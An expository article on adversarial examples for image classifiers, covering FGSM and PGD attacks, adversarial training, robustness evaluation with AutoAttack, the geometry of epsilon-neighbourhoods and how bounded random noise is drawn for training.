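# Adversarial examples in the neighbourhood of clean images, and training with bounded random noise

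## Images, classifiers and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial example is an image that a classifier gets wrong even though it lies very close to an image the classifier gets right. The difference between the two is usually too small for a person to see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported adversarial examples in neural networks and introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change that would alter a network's classification, using an approximate search because the exact minimum is hard to compute. The same altered image often also misled networks with a different design or different training data.

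Later researchers have mostly limited the perturbation in advance with a bound, called epsilon, on how much any single pixel may change. Random noise within the same bound could in principle produce every image an attacker could. Training a classifier on noisy images might therefore protect it, depending on how often the noise produces a harmful image and on what else the training includes.

### Images and classifiers

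A computer stores an image as a list of $d$ numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel (red, green and blue) for a colour one. When the numbers are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the image is a point $x$ in $d$-dimensional space. Researchers tend to call each of the $d$ numbers a pixel, so a "per pixel" bound applies to each number separately.

Four collections of labelled images recur in the experiments. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, so $d$ = 784. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of ten kinds of object and animal, 32 by 32 pixels, so $d$ = 3,072. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains colour images of the same size, each showing a digit from a photographed house number. ImageNet is far larger, with over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. At the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, $d$ = 150,528.

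A classifier takes the list $x$ and returns scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, one for each of $K$ classes. Its answer is the class with the highest score. In a neural network the scores depend on parameters $\theta$, often millions of them, which training adjusts so as to reduce a measure of error called the loss, $L(\theta, x, y)$, where $y$ is the correct class. The usual loss is the cross-entropy. It first turns the scores into probabilities and then takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class:

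$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y.$$

The loss is about 0.1 when the network assigns the correct class a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when that probability is 0.1.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, written $\nabla_x L$, is another list of $d$ numbers. Its $i$-th entry is the rate at which the loss changes as pixel $i$ increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used to compute the parameter updates in training, computes the whole list with one forward and one backward pass through the network. Training changes the parameters to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps them fixed and changes the pixels to raise it.

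### The size of a perturbation

A perturbation is the list of changes $\delta$ that turns a clean image $x$ into $x + \delta$. Three norms are commonly used to measure its size. For example, a three-pixel image might have the perturbation $\delta$ = (0.02, −0.01, 0.02). The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, which is 0.05. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, calculated as the square root of the summed squares, which is 0.03. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change, which is 0.02.

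The norms hardly differ on three pixels, but they differ widely on a real image. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image shifts by 0.031, the L-infinity norm of the change is still 0.031, while the L2 norm is about 1.7 and the L1 norm about 95. A bound on the L-infinity norm therefore allows a large total change if that change is spread over many values. Epsilon is a bound on the L-infinity norm unless another norm is named.

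Epsilon is often written as an unusual fraction, such as 8/255, because of the way computers store images. Digital images often use 8 bits per pixel value, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which allows 256 brightness levels from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts these values on a scale from 0 to 1, so an epsilon of 8/255, about 0.031, lets each value change by at most eight levels. The usual bounds are 8/255 for CIFAR-10, 4/255 for ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST, though these are as much a matter of convention as of principle. Some papers keep the 0 to 255 scale and write 8/255 as "epsilon = 8".

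Suppose the classifier assigns the correct class $y$ to the clean image $x$. An adversarial example is an image $x + \delta$ that the classifier assigns to a class other than $y$, where $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ and all values of $x + \delta$ are between 0 and 1.

### Two gradient attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the simplest way to find such an image, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM. They replaced the loss near $x$ by its straight-line approximation: a small perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by roughly the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient entry. Under a per-pixel bound, that sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full epsilon in the direction of its own gradient:

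$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

In FGSM, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss once and shifts each pixel by epsilon in the direction of its gradient's sign. If the gradient on a three-pixel image is (0.5, −2, 0.1) and epsilon is 0.02, FGSM adds (0.02, −0.02, 0.02). The predicted rise in loss is 0.02 × 2.6 = 0.052, which is epsilon times the L1 norm of the gradient. Each pixel's contribution to this rise is positive, so tiny contributions add up when an image has many pixels.

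For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) finds the strongest perturbation within the bound. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell threes from sevens in MNIST. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on images perturbed by FGSM with an epsilon of 0.25. A neural network is not linear, so the linear approximation FGSM uses may become inaccurate before the perturbation reaches its full size.

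The remedy is to take small steps and compute the gradient afresh at each one. Projected gradient descent, PGD for short, repeats the update

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which replaces the result with the nearest permitted image. For a per-pixel bound, the projection clips each pixel to within epsilon of its clean value and to the range from 0 to 1. The first point $x^{(0)}$ is either the clean image or a random point near it. The attack aims to increase the loss, even though its name includes the word "descent".

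Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used seven steps of 2/255 for training on CIFAR-10 with an epsilon of 8/255. Seven steps in the same direction could change a pixel's value by 14/255, so the perturbation can change direction along the way and still reach the limit.

Attacks are more effective when they take several steps instead of one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found that the single-step FGSM attack gave an error rate of 63% to 69% on an undefended ImageNet classifier. An iterative attack that pushed each image towards its least likely class succeeded more than 99% of the time.

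### Training at the worst point

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on clean images. Mądry and colleagues wrote the robust version as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation of each image that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to minimise the average loss at those worst points, over images $x$ with labels $y$. In practice, adversarial training attacks a batch of training images, makes an ordinary training update on the perturbed copies, and repeats the attack on the next batch using the updated network. Training on random noise would replace the maximum over $\delta$ with an average.

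Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of realistic size. The loss has many separate peaks as a function of the pixels, and gradient ascent stops at one of them without proving that it is the highest in the permitted region. With 3,072 dimensions, the region is too large to check point by point. FGSM training therefore solves a linearised version of the inner problem, while PGD training searches a little further. With seven attack steps, each PGD update needs about eight gradient computations instead of one.

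Mądry and colleagues found evidence that PGD approximates the worst-case loss near an image well. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several test images. The runs ended at distinct local maxima that were far apart but had similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find points with much higher loss, though they acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could exist. The conjecture has held up fairly well for networks trained with PGD, but poorly for networks whose gradients are of little use to an attacker. This difference accounts for much of the difficulty in measuring robustness.

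### Measuring robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when an attacker may perturb each image within epsilon. Researchers measure it by running an attack on every test image and counting the images that the classifier still labels correctly. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but an attack can also miss one that exists. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, and a weaker attack gives a higher limit.

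A CIFAR-10 network tested by Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% accuracy on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty. Repeating PGD from several random starting points also strengthens the attack, because an image then counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly after every run. On MNIST, accuracy under 40-step PGD was 93.2% with one starting point and 90.4% with twenty. The label PGD-50-10 means 50 steps, repeated from 10 random starting points.

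Far larger gaps occur when training and test use the same one-step attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network partly on FGSM examples, and its error on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Kurakin and colleagues later applied one-step adversarial training to ImageNet. At an epsilon of 8/255, their network scored 74.5% on one-step examples, close to its clean accuracy of about 77%. Against the iterative version of the same attack, it scored 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for a network with no adversarial training.

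Simple reasoning can sometimes show that a score is inflated. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban reported 70% accuracy at an epsilon of 0.7, but they tested only with FGSM. Mądry and colleagues observed that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier could tell the images apart.

PGD can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference that year and found that seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker, a protection that other attack methods could get around. Gradients can become useless simply because a classifier's scores are too large. For example, multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves the classifier's answers unchanged, but the probability of the chosen class rounds to exactly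 1, so the computed gradient of the cross-entropy becomes zero and gives PGD no direction to move in. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. Its gradients vanished in nearly every coordinate, and dividing the scores by a constant made PGD work again.

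Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the tester to choose. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. One of these maximizes the cross-entropy, and the other maximizes a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses only the scores, so vanishing gradients do not hinder it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one of 49 published models, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. For the CIFAR-10 classifier of Mądry and colleagues, it gave a robust accuracy of 44.04%, slightly below the PGD estimate.

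Using different kinds of attack matters because each can miss adversarial examples that others find. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a face classifier with a defence intended to protect privacy had 88.8% accuracy under Square Attack alone at an epsilon of 0.031, and 0% under the full set of attacks. Even AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum test for new defences.

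AutoAttack has since become the standard attack for measuring robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses it to rank entries, and an early edition lists an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy at an epsilon of 8/255. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) surveyed the 98 robust models listed for that setting and found a mean clean accuracy of 87.49% and a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. The most robust of them has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. *MeanSparse* (2024), which introduced that model, also reports 78.21% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps at the same epsilon, about three points higher than under AutoAttack.

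## The epsilon-neighbourhood of an image and what it means to be robust on it

The epsilon-neighbourhood of a clean image $x$ is the set of valid images in which every pixel value lies within epsilon of its value in $x$:

$$N_\epsilon(x) = \{\, x' \in [0,1]^d : |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \ \text{for every } i \,\}.$$

### The cube and the ball

Each pixel may take any value in its own interval, independently of the others. The permitted region is a square for two pixels, a cube for three, and a $d$-dimensional cube of half-width epsilon centred on $x$ for $d$ pixels. Limiting pixels to their valid range can remove part of this cube. A black pixel has the value 0 and can only become lighter, so its interval has length epsilon instead of twice epsilon. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit were exactly black or white, only one part in $2^{784}$ of the cube's volume would remain. The remaining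 region is still a box, because each pixel still has its own interval.

Even a small epsilon allows an enormous number of images. When epsilon is 8/255, each stored value can take up to 17 levels, from eight below its clean level to eight above, so the neighbourhood of a CIFAR-10 image can contain about $10^{3780}$ different 8-bit images.

An L2 bound instead gives a ball, the set of all images within a fixed straight-line distance of $x$. The ball and the cube differ more as the number of pixels grows. The nearest points on the cube's surface are the centres of its faces, where a single pixel has changed by epsilon and the L2 distance is epsilon. At a corner, every pixel has changed by epsilon and the L2 distance is $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. For an epsilon of 8/255 and $d$ = 3,072, that is 0.0314 × 55.4 = 1.74, about 55 times the distance to the centre of a face. The largest ball that fits inside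 a cube fills 52% of it in three dimensions but less than one part in $10^{4000}$ in 3,072 dimensions, so almost every image in the cube lies outside that ball.

The usual L2 bound on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, and neither this ball nor the cube at 8/255 contains the other. The ball allows one value to change by 0.5, about 16 times as much as the cube does. But if the change is spread evenly over all 3,072 values, the ball allows only 0.009 for each, a little over two brightness levels. The 20 robust models that Bunzel lists for the L2 bound have a mean robust accuracy of 76.36%, compared with 53.44% for the models listed for the cube. Bunzel considers the L2 bound the weaker threat, so the two averages are not directly comparable.

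### Where the values of epsilon come from

Goodfellow and colleagues justified epsilon by the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards all differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. Two scenes that differ by less than this may produce identical files, so a classifier has no good reason to treat the difference as meaningful. They argued that if the classes are well separated, the classifier should give the same answer whenever each pixel changes by an amount small enough for the sensor or storage format to discard.

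This argument supports only a very small epsilon. Rounding to 256 levels removes a change to a stored value if the change is less than half a level, or about 0.002. Goodfellow and colleagues stayed close to that limit in their best-known ImageNet demonstration, with an epsilon of 0.007, which matched the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network had converted the pixels to its own scale. The current conventions are 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, which are four and eight whole levels. Changes of that size survive storage, so a classifier that reacts to them is reacting to information in the file.

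For MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues chose 0.25 for a different reason. Each pixel roughly records "ink" or "no ink", so they thought it fair to expect a classifier to cope with variation over a range 0.5 wide. They also noted that people read the perturbed digits without difficulty. The later convention of 0.3 widens the range to 0.6.

The larger values of epsilon are therefore based on the assumption that a person would still name the same object in every image in the neighbourhood. Experiments have since tested this assumption.

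### Adversarial examples as noisy copies

Random noise spread over the whole neighbourhood can come arbitrarily close to any adversarial example in it, so we can think of each adversarial example as one of the image's noisy copies. Goodfellow and colleagues used this view when they described adversarial training as "hard example mining among the set of noisy inputs". They also pointed out that the highest loss in the neighbourhood is at least as large as the average loss over the noisy copies, so training that lowers the maximum also lowers an upper bound on the average.

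The word "noise" correctly suggests that an adversarial perturbation is small, and often describes its look, since a viewer may see faint grain or nothing at all, but it is misleading about where the perturbation comes from. An attacker computes the perturbation from the image and the classifier together, whereas bounded random noise does not depend on the classifier. In the linear approximation of the loss, FGSM changes every pixel in the direction that increases the loss. With mean-zero random noise, some pixel changes increase the loss and others decrease it, and these effects cancel on average. Many noisy copies have a lower loss than the clean image.

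Papers also differ in what they call adversarial. Kurakin and colleagues use "adversarial image" for the output of any procedure meant to approximate the worst case, even if the network classifies it correctly. If the definition instead depends on distance and error, any misclassified image close enough to the clean one is an adversarial example, however it was found. This includes images produced by random noise, although noise rarely produces one that is misclassified.

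### Three kinds of robustness

Claims that a classifier is robust to perturbations of size epsilon can mean at least three things. Let $f(x')$ be the classifier's answer for the image $x'$, $y$ the true class of the clean image, and $\mu$ a distribution of bounded random noise whose noisy copies stay in the neighbourhood. The three conditions are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{worst-case:} \quad & f(x') = y \ \text{ for every } x' \in N_\epsilon(x), \\
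\text{probabilistic:} \quad & P_{\delta \sim \mu}\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big) \ge \upsilon, \\
\text{average-loss:} \quad & \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mu}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big] \le \ell .
\end{aligned}$$

Worst-case robustness allows no error anywhere in the neighbourhood. Probabilistic robustness requires a correct answer on at least a share $\upsilon$, such as 99%, of noisy copies. Average-loss robustness, the goal of training on noisy images, requires the mean loss over the noisy copies to stay below some small number $\ell$.

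*How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) defines two kinds of stability. A classifier is "$\epsilon$-stable" at $x$ if $f(x+s) = f(x)$ for every perturbation $s$ within $\epsilon$. It is "$\epsilon$-stable with confidence $\upsilon$" if the equation holds with probability at least $\upsilon$ when $s$ is drawn from a stated distribution. The paper defines both for the L2 ball, but the same distinction applies to the cube.

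Their definitions compare the classifier's answer on the perturbed image with its answer on the original, and ignore the true class. A classifier that answers "cat" for every image is therefore $\epsilon$-stable everywhere, at any epsilon, even though it misclassifies every dog. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) calls a classifier "astute" at an image if its answer is correct throughout the neighbourhood. Robust accuracy estimates how often a classifier is astute, not how likely it is to stay correct under random noise.

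A low average loss guarantees some probabilistic robustness. When a classifier misclassifies an image, it gives another class at least as high a probability as the correct one, so the correct class has a probability of at most one half and the cross-entropy is at least 0.69. If the average loss over noisy copies is 0.01, the classifier can be wrong on at most 0.01/0.69, or about 1.4%, of them. Neither the average loss nor the error rate over noisy copies gives a similar bound on the worst case.

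A classifier can have a low average loss over the epsilon-neighbourhood of an image and still misclassify some points in it. Suppose an image has three pixels, each with the value 0.5, and epsilon is 0.02. A two-class classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 throughout the neighbourhood, except in one corner where all three pixels have risen by more than 0.018. There it gives the correct class a probability of 0.01. The corner is a cube of side 0.002 inside a cube of side 0.04, so it occupies $(1/20)^3$, or one part in 8,000, of the volume. Under noise spread evenly over the neighbourhood, the classifier is correct 99.99% of the time and its average loss is 0.011. But the image with all three pixels at 0.52 is an adversarial example, with a loss of 4.6.

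Probabilistic robustness also depends on the distribution of the noise, so a figure for it is incomplete without that distribution. If the noise moves each pixel by exactly 0.02, up or down with equal chances, it lands in the faulty corner with probability 1/8. The same classifier is then correct only 87.5% of the time, and its average loss rises to 0.58.

Sutton and colleagues found the same combination in real image classifiers. Attacks succeeded on most images, while random perturbations several times larger mostly failed to change the answer. In their view, stability under random noise hides the vulnerability to attacks, because a tester who samples noise sees only the stable behaviour. Probabilistic robustness may be enough against camera sensor noise, which does not depend on the classifier, but it offers little assurance against an attacker who can compute gradients.

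### Whether the true label stays the same

All three definitions assign the clean image's label to every other image in the neighbourhood. If a permitted change turns a 3 into a 5, a classifier that still outputs "3" is wrong but counts as robust.

Yang and colleagues looked for a conflict between labels by finding, for every image in four datasets, the nearest training image with a different label. They used an exact search and the L-infinity distance. The table gives the smallest distance for each dataset and the epsilon they took as typical for it. Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

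| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

Two neighbourhoods cannot overlap if their centres are more than twice epsilon apart, and all the distances in the table are larger than that. Yang and colleagues first removed a few faulty images. In SVHN, for example, they excluded three of the 73,257 training images, two of which were copies of the same picture with conflicting labels.

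They then proved that this separation makes perfect robustness possible in principle. Suppose images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, and a classifier assigns each new image to the class with the closest member. A clean image moved by up to $r$ is still within $r$ of its own class and at least $r$ from every other, so no other class is closer. Yang and colleagues concluded that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict on these datasets, and attributed the conflict seen in practice to the training methods.

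The proof needs the distance to every possible image of a class, but a real classifier has only a finite sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that well-separated classes can still be badly aligned, meaning that an image lies closer to an example of another class than to the examples of its own. A nearest-neighbour rule then misclassifies the image however wide the gap between classes. Separation is also a poor guide to choosing epsilon for training. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), the best overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from a training epsilon less than a fifth of the value derived from class separation.

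The argument from distances has a more basic gap, because the neighbourhood of a handwritten 3 contains a vast number of images that nobody has written or scanned, and some of them may look like a 5. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues looked for such images in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They call an ordinary adversarial example a "sensitivity" example, because the classifier reacts to a change that should not matter. In an "invariance" example, the change alters the true class but the classifier keeps its old answer. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already warned that fixing one kind of failure need not fix the other.

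Tramèr and colleagues started from 100 MNIST test digits. For each one, their program took digits of other classes, shifted and rotated them slightly, and selected the closest match as a guide for the perturbation. People then labelled the results, and a change of class counted only if more than 70% of them agreed on a new digit. At an epsilon of 0.3, the program changed the human label of 21% of the digits, and perturbations made by hand changed 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

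The result at 0.3 undermines the "ink or no ink" argument. A black pixel raised by 0.3 is still darker than mid-grey, so rounding every pixel to black or white would restore a digit that was originally pure black and white. People evidently take account of grey strokes that this rounding would erase.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a model that, for 87% of the MNIST test images, provably gave the original label at every point within 0.4 of the image. On images they had altered within that bound to try to change the class, the model agreed with the human labellers on 60% of those altered automatically and 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed the original label even for altered images that people now labelled differently.

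One reply is that 0.4 is too large for MNIST. The closest training digits of different classes are 0.737 apart, so at 0.4 their neighbourhoods overlap and no classifier can satisfy the definition on both. A smaller epsilon removes that contradiction, but a single epsilon may still be too strict for some digits and too lax for others, because some can change a lot before their class changes and others only a little. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always agrees with human labels is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, because giving each image the label of its nearest neighbour under that distance would solve the task. They also found that even models trained for an epsilon below 0.1 made more invariance errors than undefended models.

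MNIST was the only dataset on which strongly robust models existed at the time, so the experiment left open whether 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is small enough to preserve labels. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) examined this using the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which AutoAttack defeated the paper's best network. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the perturbed versions. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of these, most of the human raters chose the same wrong class as the network, which suggests that the attack had produced a recognisable object of that class.

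Bartoldson and colleagues estimate average human accuracy on the full set of attacked images at 90.46%, assuming that people would classify all the other images correctly. Discarding the invalid images raises this estimate to 96.46% and the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

These estimates are rough because only three people took part, all of them on the research team. They also misread more than a tenth of the clean versions of the 2,629 images, so some of the invalid images were probably hard to recognise before the attack. The study is still direct evidence that the constant-label assumption sometimes fails at the standard epsilon. This finding is compatible with the wide distances that Yang and colleagues measured between photographs in the dataset, since an attack can produce ambiguous images that would not occur as photographs.

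### Robust accuracy at different values of epsilon

Every image permitted at an epsilon of 2/255 is also permitted at 8/255, so a classifier's true robust accuracy can only stay level or fall as epsilon grows. A measured score that rises with epsilon therefore shows that the attack failed to find some adversarial examples. Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained ImageNet network scored 73.5% on one-step examples at 2/255, 74.0% at 4/255 and 74.5% at 8/255. They also noticed that training with a fixed epsilon made networks robust only at that value, and recommended drawing a new epsilon at random for each training image. A network that was robust throughout the neighbourhood at 8/255 would already be robust at 2/255.

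Under stronger tests, robust accuracy falls as epsilon grows, as expected. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for a one-step training method on CIFAR-10 at several values of epsilon, and *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports results for training with ten-step PGD. Both use AutoAttack to measure the robust accuracies in the table. The two columns come from different network designs, so the trend within each column is more informative than the difference between columns.

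| Epsilon | One-step training | Ten-step PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 76.14% | – |
| 4/255 | 62.12% | – |
| 8/255 | 42.43% | 46.95% |
| 12/255 | 32.13% | 33.30% |
| 16/255 | 25.89% | 22.29% |
| 32/255 | – | 11.48% |

The last figure is barely above the 10% that a classifier would score by giving the same answer to every image. Clean accuracy falls as well. With the one-step method, it drops from 89.02% at an epsilon of 2/255 to 58.43% at 16/255.

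Much larger networks and training sets do better at 8/255. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 classifier on the RobustBench leaderboard was the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, with a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. The *MeanSparse* model, which adds an operation to the same network, ranked second despite a higher AutoAttack score of 75.28%. A version of PGD adapted to that operation cut its robust accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network.

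Robustness at this level still comes with lower accuracy on clean images. Bunzel found that the CIFAR-10 models listed for 8/255 were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design.

The leading network also needed 300 million synthetic training images, and scaling up further is unlikely to help much. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and extrapolated from the results. In their extrapolation, robust accuracy levels off at about 90%, close to their estimate for people. Reaching that level by scale alone would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, which they estimate as roughly 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 high-end chips.

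## How bounded random noise is drawn and clipped

Noise training differs from ordinary training in one respect: before each update, the program adds random noise to the images. One step looks like this, where δ is the noise and x′ the noisy image:

```
for each batch of clean images x with labels y:
    δ  = new random noise, one value per pixel of each image
    δ  = clip(δ, −ε, ε)         # clip to the neighbourhood
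    x′ = clip(x + δ, 0, 1)      # clip to the pixel range
    loss = average of L(θ, x′, y) over the batch
    θ  = update(θ, gradient of loss with respect to θ)
```

The function clip(v, a, b) raises any value below a to a and lowers any value above b to b. Each noisy image keeps the label of its clean original. The program never computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, which an attack would need, so each step takes little more computation than a step of ordinary training.

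A single noisy copy of each image per step is enough to train for a low average loss. The parameter gradient at one random copy is a rough estimate of the gradient of the average loss over all noisy copies, and its errors average out to zero over many draws.

Sutton and colleagues added an extra first layer to the network that draws noise independently for every image and adds it. The layer works only during training, so the finished network classifies test images without added noise. Their procedure does not clip the noise.

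### Fresh noise and noise fixed in advance

With fresh noise, the network sees a different copy of an image each time the image comes up. In *Constant Random Perturbations Provide Adversarial Robustness with Minimal Effect on Accuracy*, Chernyak, Raj and colleagues (2021) instead drew several perturbations for each training image, usually ten, before training started, and stored the noisy copies. They then trained on the enlarged set as if its members were unrelated images. They call this noise "constant" and fresh noise "variable".

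Both methods are meant to achieve a low average loss over the neighbourhood, but fixed noise replaces that average with a sum over a few chosen points. Chernyak and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 700 passes through the training set (epochs). A network given one fresh copy per pass would train on 700 different copies of each image, while a network given ten fixed copies trains on the same ten every pass and can learn their particular noise patterns.

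The outcome of fixed noise also depends on which copies the program draws, so Chernyak and colleagues repeated each experiment with five different sets. They report a large gain in robustness from fixed noise, but using ten copies makes each pass ten times as long. They compare this to the computing time of PGD training.

### Four noise distributions

The noise can follow many distributions, and papers that describe "random noise of size epsilon" do not all mean the same one.

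**Uniform noise on the cube** changes each pixel by an amount between −ε and ε, with all amounts equally likely. Chernyak and colleagues used it with ε = 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and ε = 0.3 on MNIST.

**Random-sign noise** changes every pixel by exactly ε, up or down with equal probability, so it always lands on a corner of the cube. Kurakin and colleagues included it because it has the same structure as an FGSM perturbation, but with random signs.

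**Clipped Gaussian noise** starts from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. This distribution is unbounded, so the program has to clip the noise to the neighbourhood. Chernyak and colleagues also tried unbounded normal noise on MNIST, with σ = 0.3.

**Uniform noise in an L2 ball** makes every perturbation with an L2 norm of at most $r$ equally likely. A program can produce it by drawing $d$ normal values, dividing them by their L2 norm to get a random direction, and multiplying the result by $rU^{1/d}$, where $U$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

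The L2 length of the noise allows a comparison. The squared length is the sum of $d$ squared changes, so when $d$ is large the length is close to

$$\|\delta\|_2 \approx \sqrt{d \cdot \mathbb{E}[\delta_i^2]}.$$

For CIFAR-10, $d$ = 3,072 and ε = 8/255 = 0.0314. The mean square of a uniform change is ε²/3, which gives

$$\epsilon\sqrt{3072/3} = 0.0314 \times 32 = 1.00.$$

The lengths of individual draws have a standard deviation of about 0.008 around this value, so nearly all lie between 0.98 and 1.03. Every draw of random-sign noise has the same length as a corner perturbation, $\epsilon\sqrt{3072}$ = 1.74.

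For Gaussian noise with σ = ε, clipping affects every value more than one standard deviation from zero. This is 31.7% of them, or about 975 of the 3,072, and clipping puts each of these exactly on the bound, where its square is ε². The other 68.3% keep their values. Their contribution to the mean square, in units of ε², is

$$\int_{-1}^{1} z^2 \varphi(z)\,dz = 0.683 - 2\varphi(1) = 0.683 - 0.484 = 0.199,$$

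where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The total is 0.317 + 0.199 = 0.516, so the length is 1.74 × √0.516 = 1.25. Before clipping it was about 1.74.

Noise drawn uniformly from the L2 ball typically has a length almost equal to the ball's radius $r$. The share of the ball's volume within a distance $t$ of the centre is $(t/r)^d$, so with $d = 3{,}072$ dimensions, half of the volume lies in the outermost 0.023% of the radius. A ball of radius 1.00 therefore gives noise with the same typical length as uniform noise on the cube.

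| Distribution | Typical L2 length | Values exactly on the bound | Values beyond the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on the cube | 1.00 | none | none |
| Random signs | 1.74 | all | none |
| Gaussian with σ = ε, clipped | 1.25 | 32% | none |
| Uniform in an L2 ball of radius 1.00 | 1.00 | none | about 8% |

The last entry shows that noise of equal length can cover different neighbourhoods. Within the ball, each pixel's change is close to normal with a standard deviation of $1.00/\sqrt{3072}$ = 0.018. About 256 of the 3,072 values therefore exceed 8/255 in size, and the largest is typically about twice that bound.

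Sutton and colleagues used the same arithmetic to separate the shape of the noise from its length. They paired cubes of half-width 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 with balls of radius 3.2, 16 and 32, each radius 32 times the half-width. Even the smallest cube is about three times as wide as the usual neighbourhood on CIFAR-10.

A ball whose radius equals epsilon gives much smaller noise. At a radius of 8/255, the typical change to a pixel is only 0.0006, about a seventh of one brightness level. Saving the noisy image with 8 bits per value would round all but one or two of its 3,072 values back to the originals. If a paper gives only the number 8/255 and not the norm, the length of its noise could differ by a factor of 32.

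Length also matters when comparing noise with attacks. An FGSM perturbation that changes every pixel by epsilon has a length of 1.74, and uniform noise is 58% as long. If uniform noise does less harm than FGSM, its shorter length could be part of the reason. Random-sign noise is as long as the FGSM perturbation, so length cannot explain a difference in harm between those two.

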